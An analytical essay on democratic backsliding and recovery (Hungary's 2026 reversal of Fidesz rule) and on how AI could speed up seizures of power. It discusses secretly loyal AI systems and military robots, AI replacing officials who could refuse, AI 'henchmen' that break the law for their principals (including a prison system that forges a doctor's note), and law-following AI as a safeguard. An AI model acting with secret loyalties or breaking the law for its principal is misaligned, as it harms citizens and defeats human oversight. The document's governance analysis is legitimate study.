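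The size of Tisza's victory mattered because amending the constitution takes 133 votes, a two-thirds majority. With nine fewer seats, Tisza could have governed but could not have removed the officials whom Fidesz had appointed for long terms. Fidesz had designed an electoral system that gave the largest party a big bonus, which went to Tisza in 2026. Fidesz had been able to capture the state lawfully because a single two-thirds vote could change everything, and Tisza could use the same power to reverse that capture lawfully.

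Tisza used that power quickly. In July parliament passed an amendment to remove President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz lawmakers had elected (ABC News, *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president*, 2026). Sulyok signed it himself (Euronews, *Hungarian president signs constitutional amendment ending own mandate*, 2026). He said he had no choice because he respected the letter of the law (The Irish Times, *Hungary’s president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment*, 2026).

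ČT24 reports that the government also dissolved sixteen foundations holding public assets, which returned property with a book value of 1.28 trillion forints to state control, and set up an office to recover stolen assets. Some reversals had outside help. The new parliament repealed Orbán's ban on showing LGBTQ content to minors after the EU's Court of Justice ruled against it, according to News.at's *Umstrittenes "Kinderschutzgesetz" in Ungarn reformiert*.

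Critics say Tisza is writing laws against particular people. *Magyar Péternek a jog csak a politika szolgálóleánya* (2026), an article in the pro-Orbán daily Magyar Nemzet, objects to a new eight-year limit on prime ministers. Because the limit counts service since 1990, Orbán is the only person it currently bars. A twelve-year limit on members of parliament will apply after the 2030 election. By the newspaper's count, it would exclude half of the current opposition members and nobody from Tisza. The Venice Commission advises European states on constitutional law, and its opinion on Sulyok's removal was expected in December, about five months after he left.

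Magyar Nemzet has an obvious interest in this argument, but ČT24, the Czech public broadcaster's news channel, also asks whether the government is overstepping the rule of law in trying to restore it. Like most of Fidesz's amendments, these were lawful in the sense that the constitution permitted them. The alternative has drawbacks too. In Poland, officials whom the new government couldn't remove have blocked many of its reforms. But so far, almost unlimited power in Hungary has passed from one party to another. Recovery would seem more likely to last if Tisza gave up some of that power, for instance by making the constitution harder to amend.

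On 2 December 2026 Magyar announced the start of work on a new constitution, and in September he had said that it and a new electoral law would be in place by 2030, according to Russian state agency Sputnik's *Hungarian Government Launching Process to Develop New Constitution* (2026). If Hungary's democracy scores return to their earlier level, the country will be a clear exception to the ten-year rule, but it could not pass Bianchi and colleagues' five-year test before 2031.

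### Which means of reversal depend on people who can refuse

The V-Dem Institute attributes most recent U-turns, in which a democracy declines and then recovers, to some combination of independent courts, fair elections, broad opposition coalitions, mass protest and foreign support. Efforts to protect elections played a part in almost half of the U-turns between 2000 and 2023. Legislatures could do very little once a decline had started, although South Korea's legislature stopped a sudden seizure of power in 2024. Coups can also fail because soldiers refuse to take part, and strikes have sometimes brought down governments that had the army's support.

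We have no evidence yet about how these methods would work in a state that relied on AI, but we can ask who would have to refuse to cooperate for each one to succeed.

| Means of reversal | Who has to refuse or act | If obedient AI did their work |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | Voters, election officials, and soldiers who won't help the loser stay | People could vote, but the loser might not leave |
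| Courts | Judges, and officials who carry out rulings | Rulings might have no effect |
| Defecting soldiers | Soldiers and police | Fails |
| Strikes | Workers the state can't do without | Fails wherever machines can replace them |
| Foreign pressure | Foreign governments, lenders and suppliers | Mostly survives |

Elections are less safe than they look, even though AI doesn't stop anyone from voting, because removing a defeated leader can depend on people refusing to help that leader stay. Eleven of the 16 unsuccessful leaders in Laebens's data left because of an election defeat or a term limit. At least two of the six who lost elections tried to stay and failed because people refused to help them, though the data record both cases as ordinary electoral defeats. In January 2021 Trump asked Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, to find enough votes to reverse the result there,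 and he refused. After Jair Bolsonaro lost Brazil's 2022 election, the commanders of the army and air force rejected his proposals for keeping power, according to their own later testimony.

An AI system in Raffensperger's position might have refused more reliably than a frightened official would, if its developers had built it to put election law above any officeholder's orders. The danger comes from AI systems with singular or secret loyalties, which could let a losing candidate control both the vote count and the police who would otherwise remove him from office.

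Coups depend on refusal more directly, and existing data give a rough idea of how much. Coup attempts by officers outside the political elite fail 71 percent of the time, partly because those officers can't get enough of the army to follow them. Attempts by insiders fail 24 percent of the time. If AI gave every plotter the control over troops that insiders have, the share of attempts that fail would drop from 52 to 24 percent. If opponents still undid 30 percent of successful coups, an invented figure, the share of all attempts that failed or were later undone would fall from 66 to 47 percent. If automated police and workers also halved the rate at which opponents undid successful coups, that share would fall to 35 percent. Insiders may also succeed partly because they choose better moments, so these figures only show how the two effects combine.

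Partial automation could strengthen some strikers. If machines did nearly all the work at a port but needed twenty engineers to keep them running, those engineers could close the port by walking out. But a ruler can bribe or threaten twenty people much more easily than two thousand.

AI could also speed up a takeover so much that the people who can still refuse to cooperate act too late. Opponents who halted a democratic decline usually did so within about four years, roughly one electoral term. If AI helped a leader replace officials and take control of the courts in two years, voters might not get a chance to object until the election no longer mattered.

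AI affects foreign pressure the least, because the people who apply that pressure don't work for the ruler. AI could even strengthen it, since a government that runs on AI needs advanced chips, which only a few countries can make, and software updates that may come from abroad. Suppliers could withhold both. But they would have much less influence over a usurper in a country that develops its own AI and can produce or stockpile the chips it needs.

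## Does AI make a fast seizure of power lawful?

Fast seizures of power have usually been illegal. AI might change that if it lets a leader finish a takeover before voters, soldiers or judges can respond, but whether it does depends on which of three claims is true. AI could make lawful routes to power fast. It could let a leader break the law with little risk, because nobody is left who can resist. Or it could hide a breach of the law until the takeover is complete.

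AI could make a fast seizure of power lawful only by speeding up a lawful route to power. A president who sends drones to close parliament acts illegally even if no soldier is there to refuse the order. An executive who takes over an army through hidden instructions in its software also acts illegally, even if nobody finds the instructions for a year.

If opponents couldn't act against lawbreaking or didn't know about it, a usurper would have no need to hurry. The result would be more takeovers that are slow and unlawful, not more that are fast and lawful.

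Most of the dangers that legal scholars describe are ways of getting away with breaking the law. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) list four ways in which AI could weaken the checks on an American president. AI systems might carry out unlawful orders, or lawful but unpopular ones, that human officials would have resisted. They wouldn't leak to the press, as people did about the abuses at Abu Ghraib. They could act online without revealing that they belonged to the government, so nobody could trace the hacking of a rival politician back to it. They could also complete an unlawful action before a court stepped in.

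*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), a lecture by one of the article's three writers, comes closer to the claim that AI could make a fast seizure of power lawful. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that AI will concentrate power in the presidency through mechanisms that "fit comfortably within current constitutional doctrine". He thinks today's AI, or systems only a few years away, would be enough.

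### What AI can and can't speed up

The time AI saves in a lawful takeover depends on how much of the delay comes from work it can speed up, since it can't shorten a waiting period or bring an election forward.

Suppose a leader wants to change the constitution but needs more seats, and the next election is 24 months away. After winning it, the leader's staff need 18 months to draft amendments, rewrite ordinary laws and choose people for new posts. The constitution also requires a gap of 6 months between two votes. The whole takeover lasts 48 months. If $w$ is the months of work, $k$ is how many times faster AI does it, $d$ is the waiting period and $e$ is the time until the election, the total with AI is

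$$\frac{w}{k} + d + e = \frac{18}{10} + 6 + 24 = 31.8$$

Doing the work ten times faster would cut the takeover to about 32 months, which is still slow. Even if the work were instant, the takeover would last 30 months. AI might save less time than this, because ordinary staff could draft much of the material while waiting for the election. If they finished it all by then, the takeover would last 30 months even without AI.

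Suppose a leader can declare an emergency alone. The declaration takes an evening, but staff then need two months to write orders for every ministry, search personnel files for likely opponents and choose replacements. No law requires that delay, so if AI made the staff ten times faster, they would finish in six days.

| | Constitutional change | Emergency decree |
|---|---|---|
| Work without AI | 18 months | 2 months |
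| Work with AI | 1.8 months | 6 days |
| Required waiting | 6 months | None |
| Time until the election | 24 months | None |
| Total without AI | 48 months | 2 months |
| Total with AI | About 32 months | 6 days |
| Time saved | 34% | 90% |

The figures are invented, but with any others AI would still save the largest share of the time where the law imposes little delay.

But some of the work is physical. If half of the two months went on arresting people and occupying buildings, and AI had no robots to do that, the total would fall only to 33 days. AI also adds little to the declaration, since Gandhi, Saied and Yoon each made theirs in a day without it. But AI could let a leader do more with emergency powers before anyone reviews them. In South Korea, the National Assembly voted on Yoon's declaration within hours, so even six days would have been too long.

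Rozenshtein thinks AI will also create more emergencies. The United States already has more than forty national emergencies in force, and he expects AI to help foreign attackers hit power grids and banks faster than defenders can respond. A president could then have a permanent reason to use emergency powers, and the president's own AI systems might assess the threat. That would be a particular problem under a rule like India's in 1975, which required only that the president be satisfied that a danger existed.

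Hungary's experience suggests that AI could also speed up lawful seizures of power outside emergencies. Fidesz needed only one two-thirds vote to amend the constitution, so its new constitution probably took a year largely because of drafting and politics rather than legally required delays. A party in that position might use AI to replace a constitution within weeks. But it might prefer not to, since doing so would alarm far more people than a series of technical changes.

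### Powers that governments lack the staff to use

Governments also gain power when they start enforcing laws they used to ignore. This requires no election or waiting period, because the laws are already in force.

Rozenshtein calls the extreme case "perfect enforcement". The United States has thousands of criminal statutes and millions of regulations, far more than officials can apply, so prosecutors and agencies choose which violations to pursue. The Supreme Court has held that judges should normally not review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, because agencies have to ration their resources. If AI removed this shortage of resources, a president could enforce every rule and claim to be doing no more than fulfilling the constitutional duty to ensure that the laws are "faithfully executed". Rozenshtein's example is a system that identifies every person who has overstayed a visa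 and issues an order to immigration officers in each case.

Such a change would raise the average punishment without any new law. Suppose a legislature sets a fine of $10,000, expecting officials to catch one offender in a hundred. Offenders then pay $100 on average. If officials catch everyone, the average rises to $10,000. The government would have more power than legislators meant to give it, and could have gained it quickly and lawfully.

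But enforcing a rule against everyone doesn't by itself help a leader stay in office, and it would anger many voters. A usurper would benefit more from choosing whom to punish. American courts limit such selective enforcement, though a defendant has to prove the bias. If AI detected every offence, a usurper could find a real one for almost any target, which makes selective enforcement the strongest example of AI speeding up a lawful route to power. It is still only partly lawful, because an independent court that saw the pattern could rule against it.

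Human procedures also slow enforcement down. If AI lets an agency find 100,000 violations a year instead of 1,000, but the courts can hear only 1,000 cases, the number of convictions stays the same. Here too, AI speeds up the agency most where the law requires the least procedure, for instance where the agency can cancel a contract, suspend a licence or open an audit without a hearing first.

Rozenshtein's figures for current systems mostly concern finding things, not deciding cases. Project Maven, a US military programme that uses AI to analyse video, lets 20 people do what used to take 2,000. FBI software assesses thousands of calls to its tip line each day. These examples show that a government can now watch and sort with little labour, but not that it can build and win legal cases a hundred times faster.

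### Replacing the officials who could object

Laws depend on officials to enforce them, and officials who dislike an order can delay it. Rozenshtein saw this while working as a lawyer in the Justice Department. Nearly three million people work for the executive branch, and no president can keep track of what they all do. Civil servants stall, misread instructions or never learn what the president wants.

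He describes how AI could end that. Developers would train a model on a president's speeches, orders and posts until it could predict the president's view of almost anything, including matters the president had never considered. Agencies would then run each memo and recommendation through the model, whether it concerned a wetlands permit or the labelling of organic food. The president would occasionally check a sample of the model's answers and correct any that were wrong.

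Such a system might well be legal in the United States. Under unitary executive theory, which the Supreme Court increasingly accepts, all executive power belongs to the president, who may therefore control everyone who exercises it. Rozenshtein thinks AI would make the theory workable for the first time, and sees that as a reason to reconsider it. If bureaucratic friction protects people from tyranny, a doctrine that treats friction as a defect becomes dangerous once somebody can remove that friction.

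Yet the president would gain control over their own subordinates, not over Congress or the courts. Even a perfectly obedient executive branch couldn't lawfully pass a budget or cancel an election. But a lawful civil service reform that produced such obedience could make an illegal seizure of power easier, because fewer people could refuse to take part.

The US government has taken some early steps in using AI to manage its staff. In January 2025 the Trump administration emailed federal employees an offer of deferred resignation. According to Rozenshtein, DOGE, the cost-cutting team, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort the replies. It later asked employees to list what they had done each week and used AI to judge whether their jobs were essential. Rozenshtein points out that the same method could search for signs of disloyalty, and that Meta couldn't stop it because anyone can download and run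 the model. Federal agencies also reported nine times as many uses of generative AI as a year earlier.

Officials have talked about going much further. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) cites a Washington Post report from February 2025 in which an unnamed US official said DOGE's goal was to replace the human workforce with machines. It also cites plans that Keir Starmer, Britain's prime minister, was to announce in March 2025 for AI to take over some of civil servants' work.

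Sorting emails is much simpler than running a ministry. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* found in May 2026 that the most advanced systems had "yet to fundamentally transform the functioning of the executive branch", and it expected government to keep adopting software more slowly than business does. The examples show that some leaders want to automate administration, but not that automation has yet let any leader take power faster.

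### Power that no law yet forbids

Some preparations for a takeover are lawful because nobody has thought to ban them. When Forethought published its report in April 2025, nothing required an AI company to disclose how capable its internal models were. A company could also come to dominate many industries, and build factories that it could later convert to weapons production, without necessarily committing a crime.

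The same gap may exist in military law. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview, Davidson says current US law might allow the government to program military robots to obey only the president. He thinks the constitution clearly aims to prevent this, since it divides control of the armed forces. But the framers had no reason to mention robots, and he isn't confident that a judge who read the constitution line by line would find such an army illegal.

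Under the legality rule used here, a private company may generally do what the law doesn't forbid, so buying chips and building factories is lawful. A government needs legal authority for what it does, and the written law doesn't address a robot army loyal to one person, so such an army would be contested.

A president's loyal robots may be lawful, but taking power by disobeying a court or shutting out a legislature is not. Davidson expects a president with such robots to avoid a massacre and to ignore one check after another, sending drones to clear away protesters.

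Forethought's scenarios all end in acts that the law plainly forbids. In one, the director of a government AI project lawfully receives very broad authority, but eventually orders secretly loyal combat robots to surround the White House.

These scenarios therefore support the claims about easy and hidden lawbreaking, but not the claim that a fast takeover can be lawful. They are also only weak evidence against that claim, because a report about coups will naturally describe takeovers that end in a coup. They do suggest that AI could postpone the illegal act. A usurper might spend years on lawful preparation and break the law only on the last day. Judges would then have a clear breach to rule on, but nobody could enforce their ruling.

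If that is right, a ban on coups matters less than rules about preparing for one. If the law prohibited building secret loyalties into AI systems, or giving one person command of too many military robots, a usurper would have to break the law much earlier, while soldiers and officials could still act against the attempt.

### Can courts act in time?

Courts can suspend a government action before ruling on its legality. In the dispute over Treasury payment records, a judge limited DOGE's access nineteen days after the order that had led to that access.

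After nineteen days, about a third of two months' work would be done, so there would still be time to interrupt it. If AI made the work more than about three times faster, the government would finish before the nineteen days were up. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* warns that people would then have to seek a remedy for what had already been done, which is harder to get against the federal government and may not repair the damage. Whether it can depends on what the government did. A judge can reinstate a dismissed inspector, but can't make a leaked medical file private again or easily rerun an election.

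AI could also help the courts. One question in the article is whether developers could build government systems that comply with court orders automatically. If they could, one ruling might stop every ministry within minutes, whereas human officials would have to pass the order down and some might ignore it. Judges can also act within hours when a case is urgent. The nineteen days in the Treasury case included the time the states took to find out what was happening and sue, so a takeover's speed matters less if someone reports it early.

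But a suspension works only against acts that are, or may be, illegal. If a president has the legal power to audit every business in the country, an independent judge should allow it. Courts are a defence against easy lawbreaking and, if somebody notices in time, against hidden lawbreaking. They can't do much about a lawful route to power that has become fast, except delay it while they decide whether it is lawful.

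### AI built to obey the law

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that governments should use only "law-following" AI agents, which would serve their principals but refuse to break the law for them. The agents would have to obey a broad set of laws, including the core of constitutional and criminal law.

They contrast law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which take the law into account only when breaking it might hurt the person they serve. Suppose an illegal search would bring a minister 10 units of benefit, with a 5 percent chance of a scandal that would do 50 units of harm. The expected harm is 2.5 units, so a henchman would search. A law-following agent would refuse whatever the odds. The comparison comes from the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who described a "bad man" for whom the law is only a forecast of what will happen if he is caught.

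Human officials can be bad men too, but they may go to prison or lose a lawsuit for what they do on a superior's behalf. An AI agent faces neither risk, and replacing an official with one can also leave the victim without a remedy. In one of the article's examples, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to withhold medicine from a prisoner, who loses some of his sight. The prisoner can sue the warden. If an AI system runs the prison and does the same thing, he can't sue the system because it isn't a legal person, can't sue the staff because the system deceived them, and in some states can't sue the government because it is immune.

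O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore place legal duties on AI agents without making them legal persons. Hernandez Delgado's critical evaluation, *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), treats this as the proposal's central innovation. Governments would bar agents that hadn't proved reliable from sensitive jobs, and courts could cancel regulations that came from AI henchmen. Government agents might also refuse to deal with agents that couldn't show they were law-following, and chips might block such agents from running. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, add that governments need to verify that agents will obey the law, even when instructed to break it, before giving them power.

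AI agents that reliably refused to break the law would slow illegal seizures of power. A usurper whose machines refused to arrest legislators would have to retrain them, hack them or recruit people instead, all of which take time and risk exposure. But these agents would not slow lawful seizures, because they would still draft a valid emergency decree or audit every business in the country. As the agents became better at blocking crimes, a larger share of the remaining fast takeovers would be lawful.

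It is uncertain whether building AI systems to follow the law can work. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that AI systems can already read and reason about legal texts with some reliability, and that leading companies instruct their agents to follow the law. Rozenshtein lists the idea as a possible remedy, but notes that developers still have to work out how to teach a model what following the law means. A president could also refuse to buy such systems or veto a bill that required them.

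### Disputed law and captured courts

A law-following agent faces its hardest cases when people disagree about the law, and most attempts to take power by legal means cause such disagreement.

An AI agent could rely on its own reading of the law. O'Keefe and colleagues fear that it might reach bizarre conclusions and act on them, and Forethought fears that it might accept a loophole nobody had foreseen. It could instead follow the intentions of whoever wrote its instructions, but that would give those people enormous power, because nobody else may know what they intended.

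The agent could also predict how a court would rule. That ties it to a recognised authority, but disputes over many of the rules that bind a president never reach a court. The agent would also need limits on what it could take into account, so that it doesn't treat an act as legal because the judge takes bribes or the president will issue a pardon.

The US president can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, usually through Justice Department lawyers. If an AI agent has to accept these interpretations, the president can make an order acceptable to it by declaring the order lawful. But a law requiring agents that may reject them might interfere with the president's constitutional authority. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the question open.

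The three emergencies described earlier suggest that an agent following the constitutional text would refuse to help leaders who break clear rules but might assist one who exploits a vague rule. In South Korea it should have refused to help block the National Assembly, because Article 77 gives the president no power over the Assembly. In Tunisia it should have refused to lock parliament's doors, because Article 80 required parliament to stay in session. In India it would probably have helped put the declaration into effect, because the text required only that the president be satisfied, and he had said he was.

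Refusing to act may not be enough either. Davidson suggests that a usurper could succeed with 10 percent of an automated army if the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. An agent that stands aside whenever the law is unclear would be part of that 90 percent.

Captured courts are a harder problem, because an agent that followed the predicted rulings of Venezuela's packed supreme court would have helped to enforce the economic emergency of 2016. Forethought considers having AI systems instead predict how the judges would rule if they were sane and acting in good faith. This would protect against a corrupt court, but someone has to decide what good faith requires, and in practice that may be the company that trains the model.

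Even honest courts could gain too much power. If every government agent followed the latest ruling, one judge could redirect the whole state in an afternoon. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputes about these agents to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country. If a share $p$ of all judges would rule for a usurper, the chance that they form a majority on a panel of three is

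$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

If one judge in ten is on the usurper's side, a majority of a randomly chosen panel of three will be too in 2.8 percent of cases, whereas a usurper who could choose the judge would be certain to win. The figure rises to 50 percent if half of all judges are on the usurper's side, and to 78 percent if seven in ten are. Random panels therefore protect well against a few bad judges, but poorly against a government that has spent years appointing its own.

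In that situation, a law-following agent could even protect the takeover. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, worries that people can follow the law too strictly, noting that the United States exists because colonists illegally broke away from Britain. Davidson agrees that society should prevent blatant coups without making today's rules permanent. O'Keefe and colleagues also doubt that agents should avoid every risk of breaking the law, partly because legal systems need some disobedience to develop. Hungary's opposition was able to remove Orbán in 2026 without breaking the law because he still held elections he could lose. If his party had lawfully closed off that route too, agents that always obeyed the law would have enforced the party's rules and refused to help anyone who defied them.
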